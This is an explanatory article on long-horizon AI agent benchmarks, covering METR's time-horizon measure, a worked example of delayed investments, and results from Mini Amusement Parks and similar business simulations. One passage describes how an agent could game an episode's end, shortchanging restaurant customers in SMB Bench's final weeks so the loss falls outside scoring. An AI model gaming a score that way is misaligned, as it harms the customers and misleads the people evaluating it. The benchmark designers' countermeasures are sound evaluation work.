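# Long-horizon planning in AI agent benchmarks: what longer episodes and delayed investments measure

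## Episodes, horizons and delayed payoffs in tests of AI agents

A benchmark for AI agents is a standard task, or set of tasks, on which researchers run AI systems that act over many steps and then score the outcome. Most of these tests are short. The agent repairs a fault in a program or completes a form on a website, and a script checks the result. Since about 2025, designers have also built long tests in which an agent makes hundreds of decisions while running a simulated company or playing a management game, and money spent early may return a profit only much later. Researchers disagree about what a score on these longer tests measures, partly because they use the same few terms, especially "horizon", to mean different things.

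### From a language model to an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop. The software describes the current situation to the model, the model replies with an action, such as a command or a price, and the software carries out that action in an environment. The software then describes the new state of the environment to the model, and the loop repeats until the task ends. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, calls this software the harness, or scaffold. The harness also supplies the model's tools and prompts, keeps its notes and handles failed commands. The survey reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. A benchmark score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and a low score may be due to either.

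In a hypothetical test, an agent manages a bicycle-hire shop for one simulated year. A complete run, from opening day to the final balance, is an episode. The weather and the number of customers vary at random, and a number called the seed determines how. Two runs with the same seed get the same rainy week in June, so researchers can compare two agents under the same luck. This works less well if one agent's choices disturb later random draws. For that reason, *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a simulation of a startup, uses a separate random-number generator for each part of the simulator.

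A final balance of $20,000 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Researchers therefore check whether the agent beats a baseline, which is a simple scripted policy such as "never change the price and replace every broken bicycle". They may also report a normalised score, which is the agent's result as a percentage of a reference result, often an expert human's. If the expert finishes with $80,000, the agent's score is 25%. But if the shop opened with $10,000, the agent gained $10,000 and the expert gained $70,000, so a score based on gains would be 14%. Both percentages are correct, which is one reason to be careful about comparing normalised scores across benchmarks.

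### Three meanings of "horizon"

One way to measure an episode's length is to count decisions. Chen, Wang and Qu define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions that lead from the initial state to completion. By this definition, the horizon is a property of the task and does not depend on the system attempting it.

Episode length can also be measured by the time that passes inside the simulation. A simulated year in the hire shop takes 365 decisions if the agent sets prices every morning, but only 12 if it sets them once a month. The number of actions can even be independent of simulated time. In CEO-Bench, an agent runs its company for 500 simulated days but may take as many actions as it likes in each simulated week.

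The third meaning lies outside the simulation. It is the time a skilled human would need to do the task.

A test can be long in one of these senses and short in another. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In the simplest version, the model receives one word per turn, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A test of a thousand turns is long in steps, but no simulated time passes because the task has no simulated world. A person with the list and a calculator might need ten seconds a turn, or under three hours for all thousand. Ten people could divide the words among themselves and add up their subtotals in about twenty minutes.

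### METR's time horizon

The human-time sense of "horizon" is the most familiar, because of a widely shared chart from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure behind the chart. It uses the time a task takes people as a scale of difficulty, and a model's score is the point on that scale where it succeeds half the time.

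METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. For most tasks, the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's human duration; for some METR has to fall back on estimates. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success $p$ for a task of human duration $t$:

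$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \ln t)}}$$

Here $a$ reflects how capable the agent is and $b$ how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the duration at which $p = 0.5$, or $t = e^{a/b}$. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of $4^{1/b}$. METR therefore uses "horizon" in another sense, to describe a model rather than a task, as human duration does.

Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour time horizon does not mean that the agent works unattended for two hours, though people often misread it that way. The horizon is also not a sharp cutoff between success and failure. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the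 rest. METR does not count repetition as added length. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could work on them in parallel. The running total above would be treated the same way. A long task in METR's sense is closer to debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

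The figures have risen quickly and become harder to measure. In January METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. In March *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, said the interval was so wide because the best models had nearly exhausted the suite. By May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with those tasks.

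METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on November 20 and adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main figures from The Information: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Sinha and colleagues (2025) cited a doubling time of seven months. Most of the figures for how long the new suite's tasks take people are estimates.

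The doubling times are less sensitive to errors in human task times than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis accounting for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal steps on the horizon scale also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and found the relation nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold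 increases.

The kind of task matters at least as much. METR built its original suite from self-contained software problems with clear criteria for success. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam used internal company data to estimate 80% horizons on real workplace tasks, and got about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives values 33 and 41 times higher. So a week-long time horizon is good evidence about well-specified technical work, but weak evidence about whether the same model would make an investment that pays off months later, such as buying bicycles in March for July.

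### What a long run draws on

Buying bicycles in March is a delayed investment because the buyer spends money now and gets more back only later. An agent has to plan to make such an investment, which here means choosing present actions by their effects on later states and payoffs. Sinha and colleagues use "planning" more broadly to mean deciding which steps to take and in what order. Under their definition, a list of checks for choosing a flight is a plan, even though none of the checks has a delayed payoff. People who agree that a test "involves planning" can therefore mean different things.

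Execution is carrying out steps the agent has already chosen, without mistakes. In the shop it means ordering 40 bicycles after deciding on 40, and doing so again next month. Knowledge is what the agent understands about the steps and the world they act on, such as the fact that tourists come in summer. Memory is whether something the agent learned early is still available to it later, such as the supplier's three-week delivery time. Chen, Wang and Qu separate memory from the length of a model's context, which is the amount of text it can attend to at once. A system can have an enormous context and still start every session with no record of earlier ones. A harness can also keep a long task going with a small context by summarising along the way, at some risk of losing a detail that matters.

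An agent can have any of these abilities without the others, and failures in different abilities can produce similar scores. One agent never considers summer demand. Another decides to order 40 bicycles but types 4. A third orders the right number too late because its notes no longer include the supplier's delivery time. All three shops run short of bicycles in July, and all three may end the year with similar balances.

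A greedy, or myopic, agent chooses the action that looks best at the current step and ignores later effects. In the hire shop, it would never buy a bicycle, because the purchase lowers that day's cash. If every good action in a test brings its benefit immediately, a greedy agent can score as well as one that plans ahead.

### Why designers turned to simulated businesses and games

Many established tests roughly fit a pattern that Chen, Narasimhan and Liu describe in their case for a new kind of benchmark: the goal is clear from the start, the work is short, and the agent learns almost immediately how it did. Their examples include SWE-bench, where agents fix reported software faults, and WebArena, where agents complete tasks on websites. As agents become more reliable at such tasks, the tests provide less information about what agents could do with larger responsibilities. Other benchmarks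 cover a wider range of work but don't test longer chains of consequences. GDPval covers economically valuable tasks from many occupations, but each task ends in a single deliverable. Memory benchmarks mostly check whether an agent can store and retrieve a fact.

The way models are trained is another reason to test them on slow consequences. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its attempts turn out, has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes. Most investments are made under those conditions, so skill at quickly checked tasks may not carry over to them.

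Researchers use simulated businesses and games to try to combine slow consequences with automatic scoring. The simulator compresses a year into a run that they can repeat with other seeds, and they can score the run by its closing balance, without a judge. Within the run, the agent may still wait a long time to learn whether a decision was good. Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a vending-machine business, was an early example. Later designs added more kinds of decisions and made conditions change during the run.

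Longer episodes make failures harder to diagnose when a benchmark reports only a final score. Chen, Wang and Qu find across the literature they survey that a single reward or pass-or-fail check becomes less informative as the horizon grows. When an agent fails a ten-step task, there are only ten steps to check for the cause. After several hundred decisions, many of which affected later ones, a poor final balance could have come from almost any of them.

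Researchers disagree about how to read such scores. Mini Amusement Parks, a game in which the agent manages a theme park, and similar benchmarks use longer episodes with delayed investments to show whether an agent can plan. Sinha and colleagues, and others who study execution, argue that a longer run gives an agent more chances to make mistakes, so its score can fall even when its plan is sound. CEO-Bench instead tests planning, information-gathering and adaptation together, because running a company requires all three. Other researchers think length matters little, because the difficulty of planning depends on how the payoffs are arranged, for example whether an attractive early reward leads away from a larger late one. These views imply different answers about which ability has failed when an agent's score falls as episodes lengthen.

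## How a delayed investment separates a planner from a greedy agent

When some actions bring rewards only after a delay, a greedy agent may fall behind one that plans, and the size of the gap depends partly on the length of the episode. A small invented example is enough to show this.

### A workshop with two machines

An imaginary workshop opens with 300 in cash and earns 10 a day. Machine A costs 300, starts working 10 days after purchase and adds 10 a day to income. Machine B costs 600, also takes 10 days to start and adds 40 a day, but the workshop can buy it only once A is working. The workshop can buy only one of each, neither has resale value, and the score is the cash in hand on the last day.

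The greedy agent never buys a machine, so after $T$ days it has $300 + 10T$.

A planner can spend all its money on A on opening day. It earns 100 while it waits for the machine and 20 a day afterwards, so it finishes with $100 + 20(T - 10)$, or $20T - 100$. This is more than the greedy agent's total if $T$ is greater than 40, and less if $T$ is under 40. A's break-even length, the shortest episode in which the purchase gets its money back, is therefore 40 days.

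With A running, the planner has 600 on day 35 and buys B, which takes its cash back to zero. It earns 200 over the next ten days and 60 a day from day 45. It finishes with $200 + 60(T - 45)$, or $60T - 2{,}500$, which is more than it would have with A alone if the episode lasts more than 60 days.

Both results fit one rule. A machine that costs $C$, takes $L$ days to start and adds $r$ a day, bought on day $s$, pays for itself if

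$$T > s + L + \frac{C}{r}$$

This gives 40 days for A (0 + 10 + 30) and 60 days for B (35 + 10 + 15). Once running, B earns back its price twice as fast as A. It needs a longer episode only because the workshop can't afford it until day 35.

Over 50 days, the workshop ends with 800 if it buys nothing, 900 with only machine A, and 500 with both machines. Over 100 days, it ends with 1,300, 1,900 and 3,500, respectively. The table shows the greedy agent's cash as a percentage of the best possible result, with and without machines on sale.

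| Episode | Best possible cash | Greedy agent's cash | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days, no machines | 800 | 800 | 100% |
| 100 days, no machines | 1,300 | 1,300 | 100% |
| 50 days, machines on sale | 900 | 800 | 89% |
| 100 days, machines on sale | 3,500 | 1,300 | 37% |

Doubling the episode's length doesn't change the greedy agent's score if there is nothing to invest in. Putting the machines on sale in the 50-day episode lowers its score by 11 points, and doing both lowers it by 63. The agent's ability and behaviour are the same in all four cases. It finishes with more money in the longer episode, but the best possible result rises much faster. With 200 days its score would be 24%, and it would never fall below 17% however long the episode lasted, because the greedy agent earns 10 a day while the planner earns 60.

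Break-even lengths are harder to find in real benchmarks, but they can affect how agents rank. In CEO-Bench, an agent may have to spend money weeks before it brings in revenue. The best run Chen and colleagues recorded turned $1 million into $12.6 million over 500 days. If the simulation had stopped after a month, the same run might have ranked below an agent that just kept its money. Chen and colleagues also tried a 50-day version, in which no model finished above its starting balance, and they conclude that current models are weak even at short-term goals. That may be right, since an agent that saw it could not earn back its spending in time could have spent very little. But 50 days may also be too short for a company with no customers to make a profit, in which case finishing below the starting balance is weak evidence about skill.

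### The same drop without a planning error

A third agent makes the best choices it can but loses 20% of all income, perhaps because it keeps making mistakes with invoices, so it receives 8 where the others receive 10. Over 50 days, it buys A at once and finishes with 720, which is 80% of the best result. Over 100 days, it can't afford B until day 43, eight days later than the efficient planner, and it finishes with 2,424, about 69% of the best result of 3,500.

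The wasteful planner's score also falls in the longer game, although its planning is faultless in both. Over 100 days it finishes 1,076 short of the best result. Waste accounts for 820 of this, a fifth of the 4,100 that the efficient planner earns. That is 23% of the efficient planner's final cash, because machines cost the same however wasteful the buyer is. The other 256 is what B would have brought in, after waste, during the eight-day delay. Without machines, the wasteful planner's score would have fallen much less, from 88% over 50 days to 85% over 100.

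The loss compounds because lost income also delays the purchases that would have raised later income. In the workshop, the compounding stops once there is nothing left to buy, and by day 200 the wasteful planner is back up to 76%. In many business simulations, there is still something to buy for most of the run. If an agent could reinvest everything at a constant rate of return, losing 20% of its income would cut its growth rate by 20%. By the time an efficient agent had multiplied its money by 100, the wasteful one would have multiplied its money by $100^{0.8}$, or about 40. It would score about 40%, roughly what the greedy agent gets in the 100-day workshop.

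At some episode lengths, the two agents get similar scores in the workshop. In a 72-day episode, the greedy agent scores 56% and the wasteful planner 59%. A researcher couldn't tell from the scores alone which agent can plan, but could tell from the purchase records, because the planner bought both machines and the greedy agent bought none.

Benchmark designers describe how early decisions affect later results. In *SidConArena*, Feng, Chen and He (2026) had language models trade resources, run production and bid for long-term assets. The models sometimes overpaid for ships, the currency used in the auctions. The researchers argue that even small pricing errors can compound, because trades, production and auctions affect one another from turn to turn. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a year-long simulation of a startup, each completed job builds trust with the client, and trust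 can cut the work on that client's later jobs by up to half. An agent that misses a deadline pays a penalty of 35% of the advertised reward and also misses out on trust that would have made later jobs quicker, which may well cost it more than the penalty.

### Prerequisites, cash and irreversible choices

The rule that A must come before B changes little in the workshop, because A is worth buying anyway. Suppose instead that A produced nothing. Buying it would lose 300 on its own, but it would still be the right choice over 100 days, because the workshop could afford B on day 60 and would finish with 1,600, against 1,300 with no machines. An agent that calculated the return on each purchase separately would reject A, even if it looked ahead to day 100. It would have to consider the two purchases together to see that A is worth buying.

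Research in Mini Amusement Parks works similarly. In medium mode, players pay for research to unlock better tiers of rides, shops and staff in a fixed order. Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* that order and timing both matter. A player who researches an expensive ride too early can't afford to build it, and the park may deteriorate if a player attracts crowds before researching better staff.

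An agent can meet some prerequisites for later rewards without giving up immediate ones. In YC-Bench (He et al.), completing a job brings in money and also raises the company's prestige, which gives access to better-paid jobs, so a greedy agent makes some progress without planning ahead. The benchmark includes a greedy baseline that, on every turn, accepts the job with the highest reward and assigns all its employees to it. This policy also exposes the baseline to dishonest clients, roughly a third of the total, who offer attractive rewards and then add work after the agent has accepted. A model that beats the baseline may therefore have planned further ahead, or it may only have identified which clients cheat.

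Limited cash affects how long an episode must be before greed starts to show. If the workshop had the same machines but opened with 900, a planner could buy A on opening day and B on day 10, and would finish a 50-day episode with 2,100. The greedy agent would finish with 1,400, a score of 67% instead of 89%. In the original version, the shortage of cash delays B so much that a 50-day test ends before the decision that matters most.

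Irreversible choices mostly hurt agents that invest badly. Buying B on day 35 of a 50-day episode leaves the workshop with 500 instead of 900, and no later choice can recover the 400. If a dealer took machines back at full price, the agent could undo the mistake the next day. The greedy agent avoids this error because it never buys, but it can't recover the time it spends without machines. An agent that ignores the machines for 30 days and then plans perfectly finishes a 100-day episode with 2,600, or 74%.

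A delayed investment can also be money spent to keep a customer's business. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, in which an agent buys fresh produce for a wholesaler over a 90-day quarter. When stock runs short, the agent can fill a restaurant's order from emergency local supplies at about 2.5 times the wholesale price, or it can send less than the restaurant ordered. Sending less can be cheaper that morning. But in the quarters where customers react, the wholesaler loses two-thirds of the account's volume after three weeks of deliveries that fall 10% short. The emergency purchase is therefore an investment in the restaurant's future orders, though an agent could easily mistake it for waste.

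### What counts in the final score

Buying B in the 50-day workshop was a mistake only because the machines were worth nothing at the end. If the final score counted them at their purchase price, the workshop would be worth 1,400 with both machines, 1,200 with A alone and 800 with neither. Buying B would then be the right choice, and the greedy agent's score would fall from 89% to 57% with no change in its behaviour. B is worth buying in the 50-day game if the score counts machines at more than two-thirds of their price.

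Valuing assets at full cost also makes the benchmark a weaker test of patience. A purchase turns cash into something of equal value, so it doesn't lower the score that day, and an agent that looks only at its current score has no reason to refuse it. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this kind. An agent manages 20 vending machines for 180 days, and its final score is cash plus unexpired stock at cost. The agent can still lose money by buying too much, through storage charges and expired goods.

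The choice of scoring rule can decide which run looks best. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) uses net worth as its main measure, counting unsold stock at its wholesale price as well as cash. Across the runs of the two best models, only one finished with more cash than the $500 it started with, and it was not the run with the highest net worth. The run with the highest net worth had been piling up stock, apparently because the model kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from storage. Backlund and Petersson call this a degree of mismanagement. The second version of the benchmark scores only the money balance at the end of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page.

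Counting only cash makes a sound purchase shortly before the end look like a loss, so several benchmarks also count some of the value of what the agent owns. In *RetailBench* (2026), a supermarket simulation, stock loses value in a straight line over its shelf life, so goods halfway to their expiry date count at half their cost. Mini Amusement Parks counts rides and shops at the price the player could sell them for, and adds a small amount for completed research. In *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a football-management game runs for 20 simulated years, and net worth includes players at 80% of their value and unfinished facilities at 50%. Cash above three times the annual wage bill counts at only 30%, so an agent can't do well by hoarding it. The measure is averaged over the last three seasons, which leaves little to gain from selling everything in the final month.

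An agent can also exploit the end of an episode by neglecting things that would hurt the business only after the episode ends. In the last two weeks of an SMB Bench quarter, an agent could send restaurants less than they ordered, and the episode would end before they reacted. Bansal and colleagues therefore deduct an estimate of the orders that the business will lose over the next 28 days because of earlier shortages. They also write off closing stock that the business could not expect to sell before it expired, so a full warehouse on the last day doesn't raise the score by itself. These adjustments keep the agent's incentives closer to those of a business that continues operating, but they also make the score depend on the designers' forecasts of future sales.

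### When to stop investing

The break-even rule also gives the last date on which each purchase makes sense. With $T$ fixed, a machine is worth buying only before day $T - L - C/r$. In a 100-day workshop, that is day 60 for A by itself and day 75 for B. An agent that buys B on day 80 spends 600 and earns back only 400, from ten days of extra income. A good planner therefore invests early and then stops, so its behaviour in the last weeks looks just like the greedy agent's.

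Demaine, Ito and colleagues (2018) proved a version of this in *Cookie Clicker*, a study of a game in which players spend cookies on items that produce more cookies. The aim in their main version is to reach $M$ cookies as quickly as possible. The best strategy always has a buying phase followed by a waiting phase in which the player buys nothing. During the buying phase, a player who intends to buy an item next should do so as soon as it is affordable, since waiting only loses the cookies it would have made. With one item of cost $y$ that adds $x$ to a production rate of $G$, the player should keep buying as long as

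$$\frac{M}{y} \geq 1 + \frac{G}{x}$$

As $G$ grows, each further copy saves less time, until it is quicker to wait. Items in their model start working immediately, so there is no equivalent of the ten-day delay. (Whether simple greedy rules can find a good order of purchases is a separate question, which they also study.)

Feng and colleagues define the value of a position in their game as the current worth of the agent's resources plus the discounted income it can expect from its production in each remaining turn. A planner has to estimate this value, while a greedy agent looks only at its present resources. The sum covers fewer turns as the game goes on, and on the last turn productive capacity is worth only what it can still turn into points. Feng and colleagues recommend investing first, letting production build up, and converting it into score towards the end.

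The same arithmetic causes trouble in power system planning, where models choose which plants to build over several decades and have to stop at some year. *Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews the resulting "end effects". Near the final year, a model makes increasingly short-sighted choices. It favours gas turbines, which are cheap to build and expensive to run, over wind, solar and hydropower, because it counts the full cost of building those but only a few years of their use. Modellers often credit each plant with a salvage value for its unused life. Without discounting, a common formula for this value gives the same straight-line depreciation that RetailBench applies to groceries. The few studies that have checked find that salvage values reduce end effects but don't remove them. Extending the model well past the year of interest also helps. Operations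 researchers use the term "decision horizon" for the shortest length at which the end no longer affects the first choice, which is 40 days in the workshop.

These effects are errors in energy planning because the country will still need electricity after the model's last year. In a benchmark, nothing happens after the last day, so an agent that knows the date and the scoring rule should invest less as that day approaches. Wang and colleagues treat this as a separate ability and measure whether models spend less on stadium facilities and youth academies in the final seasons. An agent that keeps building until the last day has also misjudged the future, although counting its investments would make it look more far-sighted than a planner that stopped.

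## The view that longer games with investments test planning

In the workshop, the greedy agent fell further behind when the game was longer and there were machines to buy. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, at the startup Skyfall AI, built Mini Amusement Parks partly because they expected AI agents with little foresight to fall behind people in the same way. They conclude from their results that current models are myopic.

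The game also tests whether an agent can learn how a park works by experiment, lay it out sensibly and cope with unpredictable guests. The comparison for planning is between the easy and medium modes, and Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues describe the importance of long-horizon planning as the key difference between them. They consider Vending-Bench the closest earlier benchmark but regard it as saturated, because language models already beat its human score, which came from a single person.

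### A day in the park

The park is a grid of 20 by 20 squares with an entrance, an exit and paths between them. Each morning the player takes one action, such as building a ride, hiring a janitor, changing a price or setting a research programme, or waits. The park then opens and the simulator plays out the whole day. The number of decisions therefore equals the number of days, unlike in CEO-Bench. Because each action uses up the day's turn, a player who moves a carousel can't build a new one until the next day.

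Guests arrive with some money and energy, and they get hungry, thirsty and bored during the day. They choose where to go partly at random, but prefer attractions that are nearby or new to them. The number of guests depends on the rides' total capacity and the park's rating. Exciting rides and guests who leave happy raise the rating, though each extra copy of the same ride adds less. Dirt and breakdowns lower the rating, so cleaning the park affects the next day's income even if the player never invests in anything.

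The score is the park's value on the last day, with rides and shops counted at their resale price, 66% of what they cost. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues print a sample state from step 5, early in a medium game. The player has $387 in cash and owns a carousel, a drink shop and a food shop, which cost $550 in total and would sell for $363. With the cash included, the park is worth $750.

The carousel in that park cost $250, so buying it lowered the park's value by $85. On the sample day it took $64 in fares and cost $15 to run. At that rate it makes up the lost value in two days and earns back its full price in a little over five. An agent needs very little foresight to see that a carousel is worth buying.

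### Easy and medium

Easy mode lasts 50 days, and the player can buy anything in the game they can afford from the first day. Rides, shops and staff come in four tiers, named yellow, blue, green and red in order of price. Medium mode lasts 100 days and starts with only the yellow tier available. The player must unlock the other tiers in order through research, separately for each type of ride, shop or employee.

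Research costs $2,000 a day at the slow setting, $8,000 at medium and $32,000 at fast. It continues until the player stops it, the money runs out or the chosen topics have nothing left to unlock. Each day of research also adds $1,500 (slow), $3,000 (medium) or $6,000 (fast) to the park's final value. Slow research therefore returns three-quarters of its cost to the score, and fast research less than a fifth, but the player can't spend this credit during the game. The small park in the sample made a profit of $91 that day, so one day of slow research would cost it about 22 days of profit.

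The first of three sequencing mistakes that Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues describe is researching a ride before the player can afford to build it. A yellow roller coaster costs $1,000 and a blue one $18,000, so a player who unlocks the blue coaster with $5,000 in the bank has paid for research they can't yet use. The same player could have unlocked the blue carousel, which costs $1,500. It holds 14 guests to the coaster's 12, but it is less exciting and its highest fare is $6 instead of $20.

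A player may also research things that don't fit the strategy. For example, unlocking better Ferris wheels wastes time and money if the player doesn't plan to build one.

The last mistake is to draw large crowds before researching better staff. A blue janitor cleans about 2.7 times as fast as a yellow one and walks twice as fast. The player could hire several yellow janitors instead, but hiring each one takes up a morning. A player who foresees the crowds will research janitors before the park gets dirty, when the expense seems unnecessary.

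In all three cases, the mistake comes well before its consequences. According to Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, doing well on medium depends on "forecasting future constraints and opportunities" and on ordering investments so that rides and staff are available when the park needs them.

### The scores

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues ran each model in both modes on three park layouts, with three seeds per layout. A simple harness gave the model the game manual, its objective, and the states and actions of the last five days, and the model wrote down its reasoning before choosing each action. The score is a percentage of the human result on the same layout and mode. The human results come from a public leaderboard where people can replay a layout as often as they like and share strategies, so they represent expert play after practice. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues call them an empirical upper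 bound and caution against a direct comparison.

GPT-5 scored 13.89% on easy and 7.16% on medium in the first version of the paper, from November 2025, but 8.80% and 4.44% in the July 2026 revision. Better human play seems to explain the change. If the human record on one medium layout rose from $1.04 million to about $1.98 million and nothing else changed, the original runs would produce exactly the revised medium scores for both GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano. The table uses the November figures, with standard deviations across the nine runs. The park values are averages over the three layouts.

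| Player | Easy score | Medium score | Easy park value | Medium park value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.89% ± 11.16 | 7.16% ± 8.36 | $120,600 | $93,000 |
| Grok 4 | 6.62% ± 14.50 | 0.62% ± 0.39 | $54,100 | $11,500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.53% ± 5.75 | 1.43% ± 1.40 | $34,900 | $22,100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.96% ± 8.23 | 0.64% ± 0.29 | $28,500 | $12,300 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.36% ± 0.28 | 0.64% ± 0.78 | $2,400 | $7,500 |
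| Humans | 100% | 100% | $835,300 | $2,062,700 |

Four of the five models scored lower on medium than on easy, while GPT-5 Nano rose from 0.36% to 0.64% (0.29% to 0.44% in the revision). GPT-5 Nano did so badly on easy that it could rarely have afforded the higher tiers. Having to unlock them on medium therefore probably made little difference to it, and it had 50 more days to play.

The dollar values support the planning view better than the percentages do. In the workshop example, the greedy agent's normalised score fell as the episode got longer, but it still ended with more money. Here the four stronger models ended with less valuable parks after 100 days than after 50, while the human figure rose about two and a half times. The higher human reference therefore can't fully explain the agents' lower percentages. However, comparing the two modes may not isolate planning, because the agents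 also began with fewer things to buy on medium.

Results vary so much between runs that any single model's drop from easy to medium is uncertain. Grok 4's easy score depends heavily on one run. The mean and standard deviation of its three easy games on the islands layout imply that one park finished at about $340,000 and the other two averaged about $13,000. Without that run, Grok 4's easy score would be about 1.8% instead of 6.62%, still above its medium score but by much less. GPT-5's average result fell on two layouts, from $154,000 to $79,000 on the islands and from $39,000 to $22,000 on another, but rose slightly on the third, from $169,000 to $178,000.

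Most of this spread probably comes from the agents making different decisions, and little from the guests' random choices alone. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues replayed identical sequences of actions ten times, final park value varied less than revenue or cash, and the variation shrank as parks grew.

The gap is also often quoted as a multiple. In the revision, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report that expert humans outperform agents by 11.4 times on easy and 15.3 times on medium. The medium figure implies an agent score of about 6.5%, higher than GPT-5's 4.44%, so it apparently refers to GPT-5 after practice, as the corresponding figure in the first version did. The multiples therefore understate how much GPT-5's score without practice dropped from easy to medium.

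### What agents did with research

As in the workshop, the record of what an agent bought is more informative than its final score. Models researched rides far more than anything else, and roller coasters most of all. Agents other than GPT-5 unlocked the blue roller coaster in 14 runs but never built one in 13 of them. This is the first of the three sequencing mistakes. The ride cost $18,000, which the agents couldn't afford because they had just spent their money on unlocking it.

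Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to build a small park and then wait until they could pay for a single step of research. A park that earns $100 a day needs 20 days to save for one day of research at the slow setting. GPT-5 kept expanding until its profits could support research, which Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues suggest may be one reason for its greater success. It was the only model that consistently used what it unlocked. But it tended to start with the blue roller coaster, the most expensive of the blue rides, and in one game it built its first one 16 days after unlocking it. In some games GPT-5 did no research.

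Agents rarely researched shops and almost never researched staff. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found one case of staff research, in which GPT-5 unlocked blue-tier janitors and mechanics after it had practised. Expert humans usually research every type of ride, shop and employee to at least the blue tier.

GPT-5's parks show the effects of this neglect. As the crowds grew, the yellow janitors and mechanics could no longer keep up, and attendance began to swing from one day to the next. A busy day left the park dirty, so few guests came the next day, the janitors caught up, and the crowds returned. Better staff would have broken the cycle, but GPT-5 built more roller coasters, even though guests were staying away and each extra copy added less to the rating.

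The models also often waited. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini did so on more than 40% of their turns, which in a medium game is over 40 unused actions. Waiting to save money can be right, and the planner in the workshop had to do it before buying its second machine. In the park, though, an agent can nearly always do something useful while it saves, such as adjusting a shop's stock or moving a badly placed ride, which is free. The best human players almost never wait. GPT-5 waited on only 2.65% of its turns and still scored far below them, so waiting accounts for only part of the gap.

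Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues call this behaviour myopic because agents pursue one nearby goal, such as the next ride, without working out what the park will need once they reach it. They use the word loosely, since a strictly greedy agent would never pay for research. An agent that unlocks an $18,000 ride it can't afford has looked ahead, but only as far as unlocking the ride. GPT-5 was closer to strictly greedy when it refused to research staff while its park deteriorated.

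Some of the errors may have causes other than poor planning. Grok 4 sometimes researched one topic for a day, saved up again, and then started on a different topic, finishing neither. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues attribute this to Grok losing track of what it was researching. Because Grok had only five days of history in view, the cause could be a memory failure as easily as poor planning.

Poor layout also held the agents back. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues used a simple rule to decide where things went, while the model made every other decision. The rule kept the park compact, placed rides near water, which makes them more exciting, and placed specialty shops beside paths. On easy, this raised GPT-5 from 13.89% to 21.55% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 4.53% to 8.39%. GPT-5's gain is slightly larger than its 6.73-point drop between easy and medium. The researchers ran this test on easy to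 separate layout from planning, but better placement would presumably help on medium too, because a more profitable park can pay for research sooner.

### Practice in the sandbox

Most of the human players had probably seen the game before. The models were playing for the first time with only a manual, so they might have neglected janitors because they didn't know how much dirt a crowd leaves. The manual explains that dirt lowers the rating, but players learn how quickly it builds up mainly by watching a park.

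The sandbox mode gives an agent 100 days of practice on layouts that are not part of the test. The agent can undo a day, switch layouts, unlock all research or give itself $99,999,999 without using up any of those days. It takes notes as it practices, and the harness adds them to its instructions for the test.

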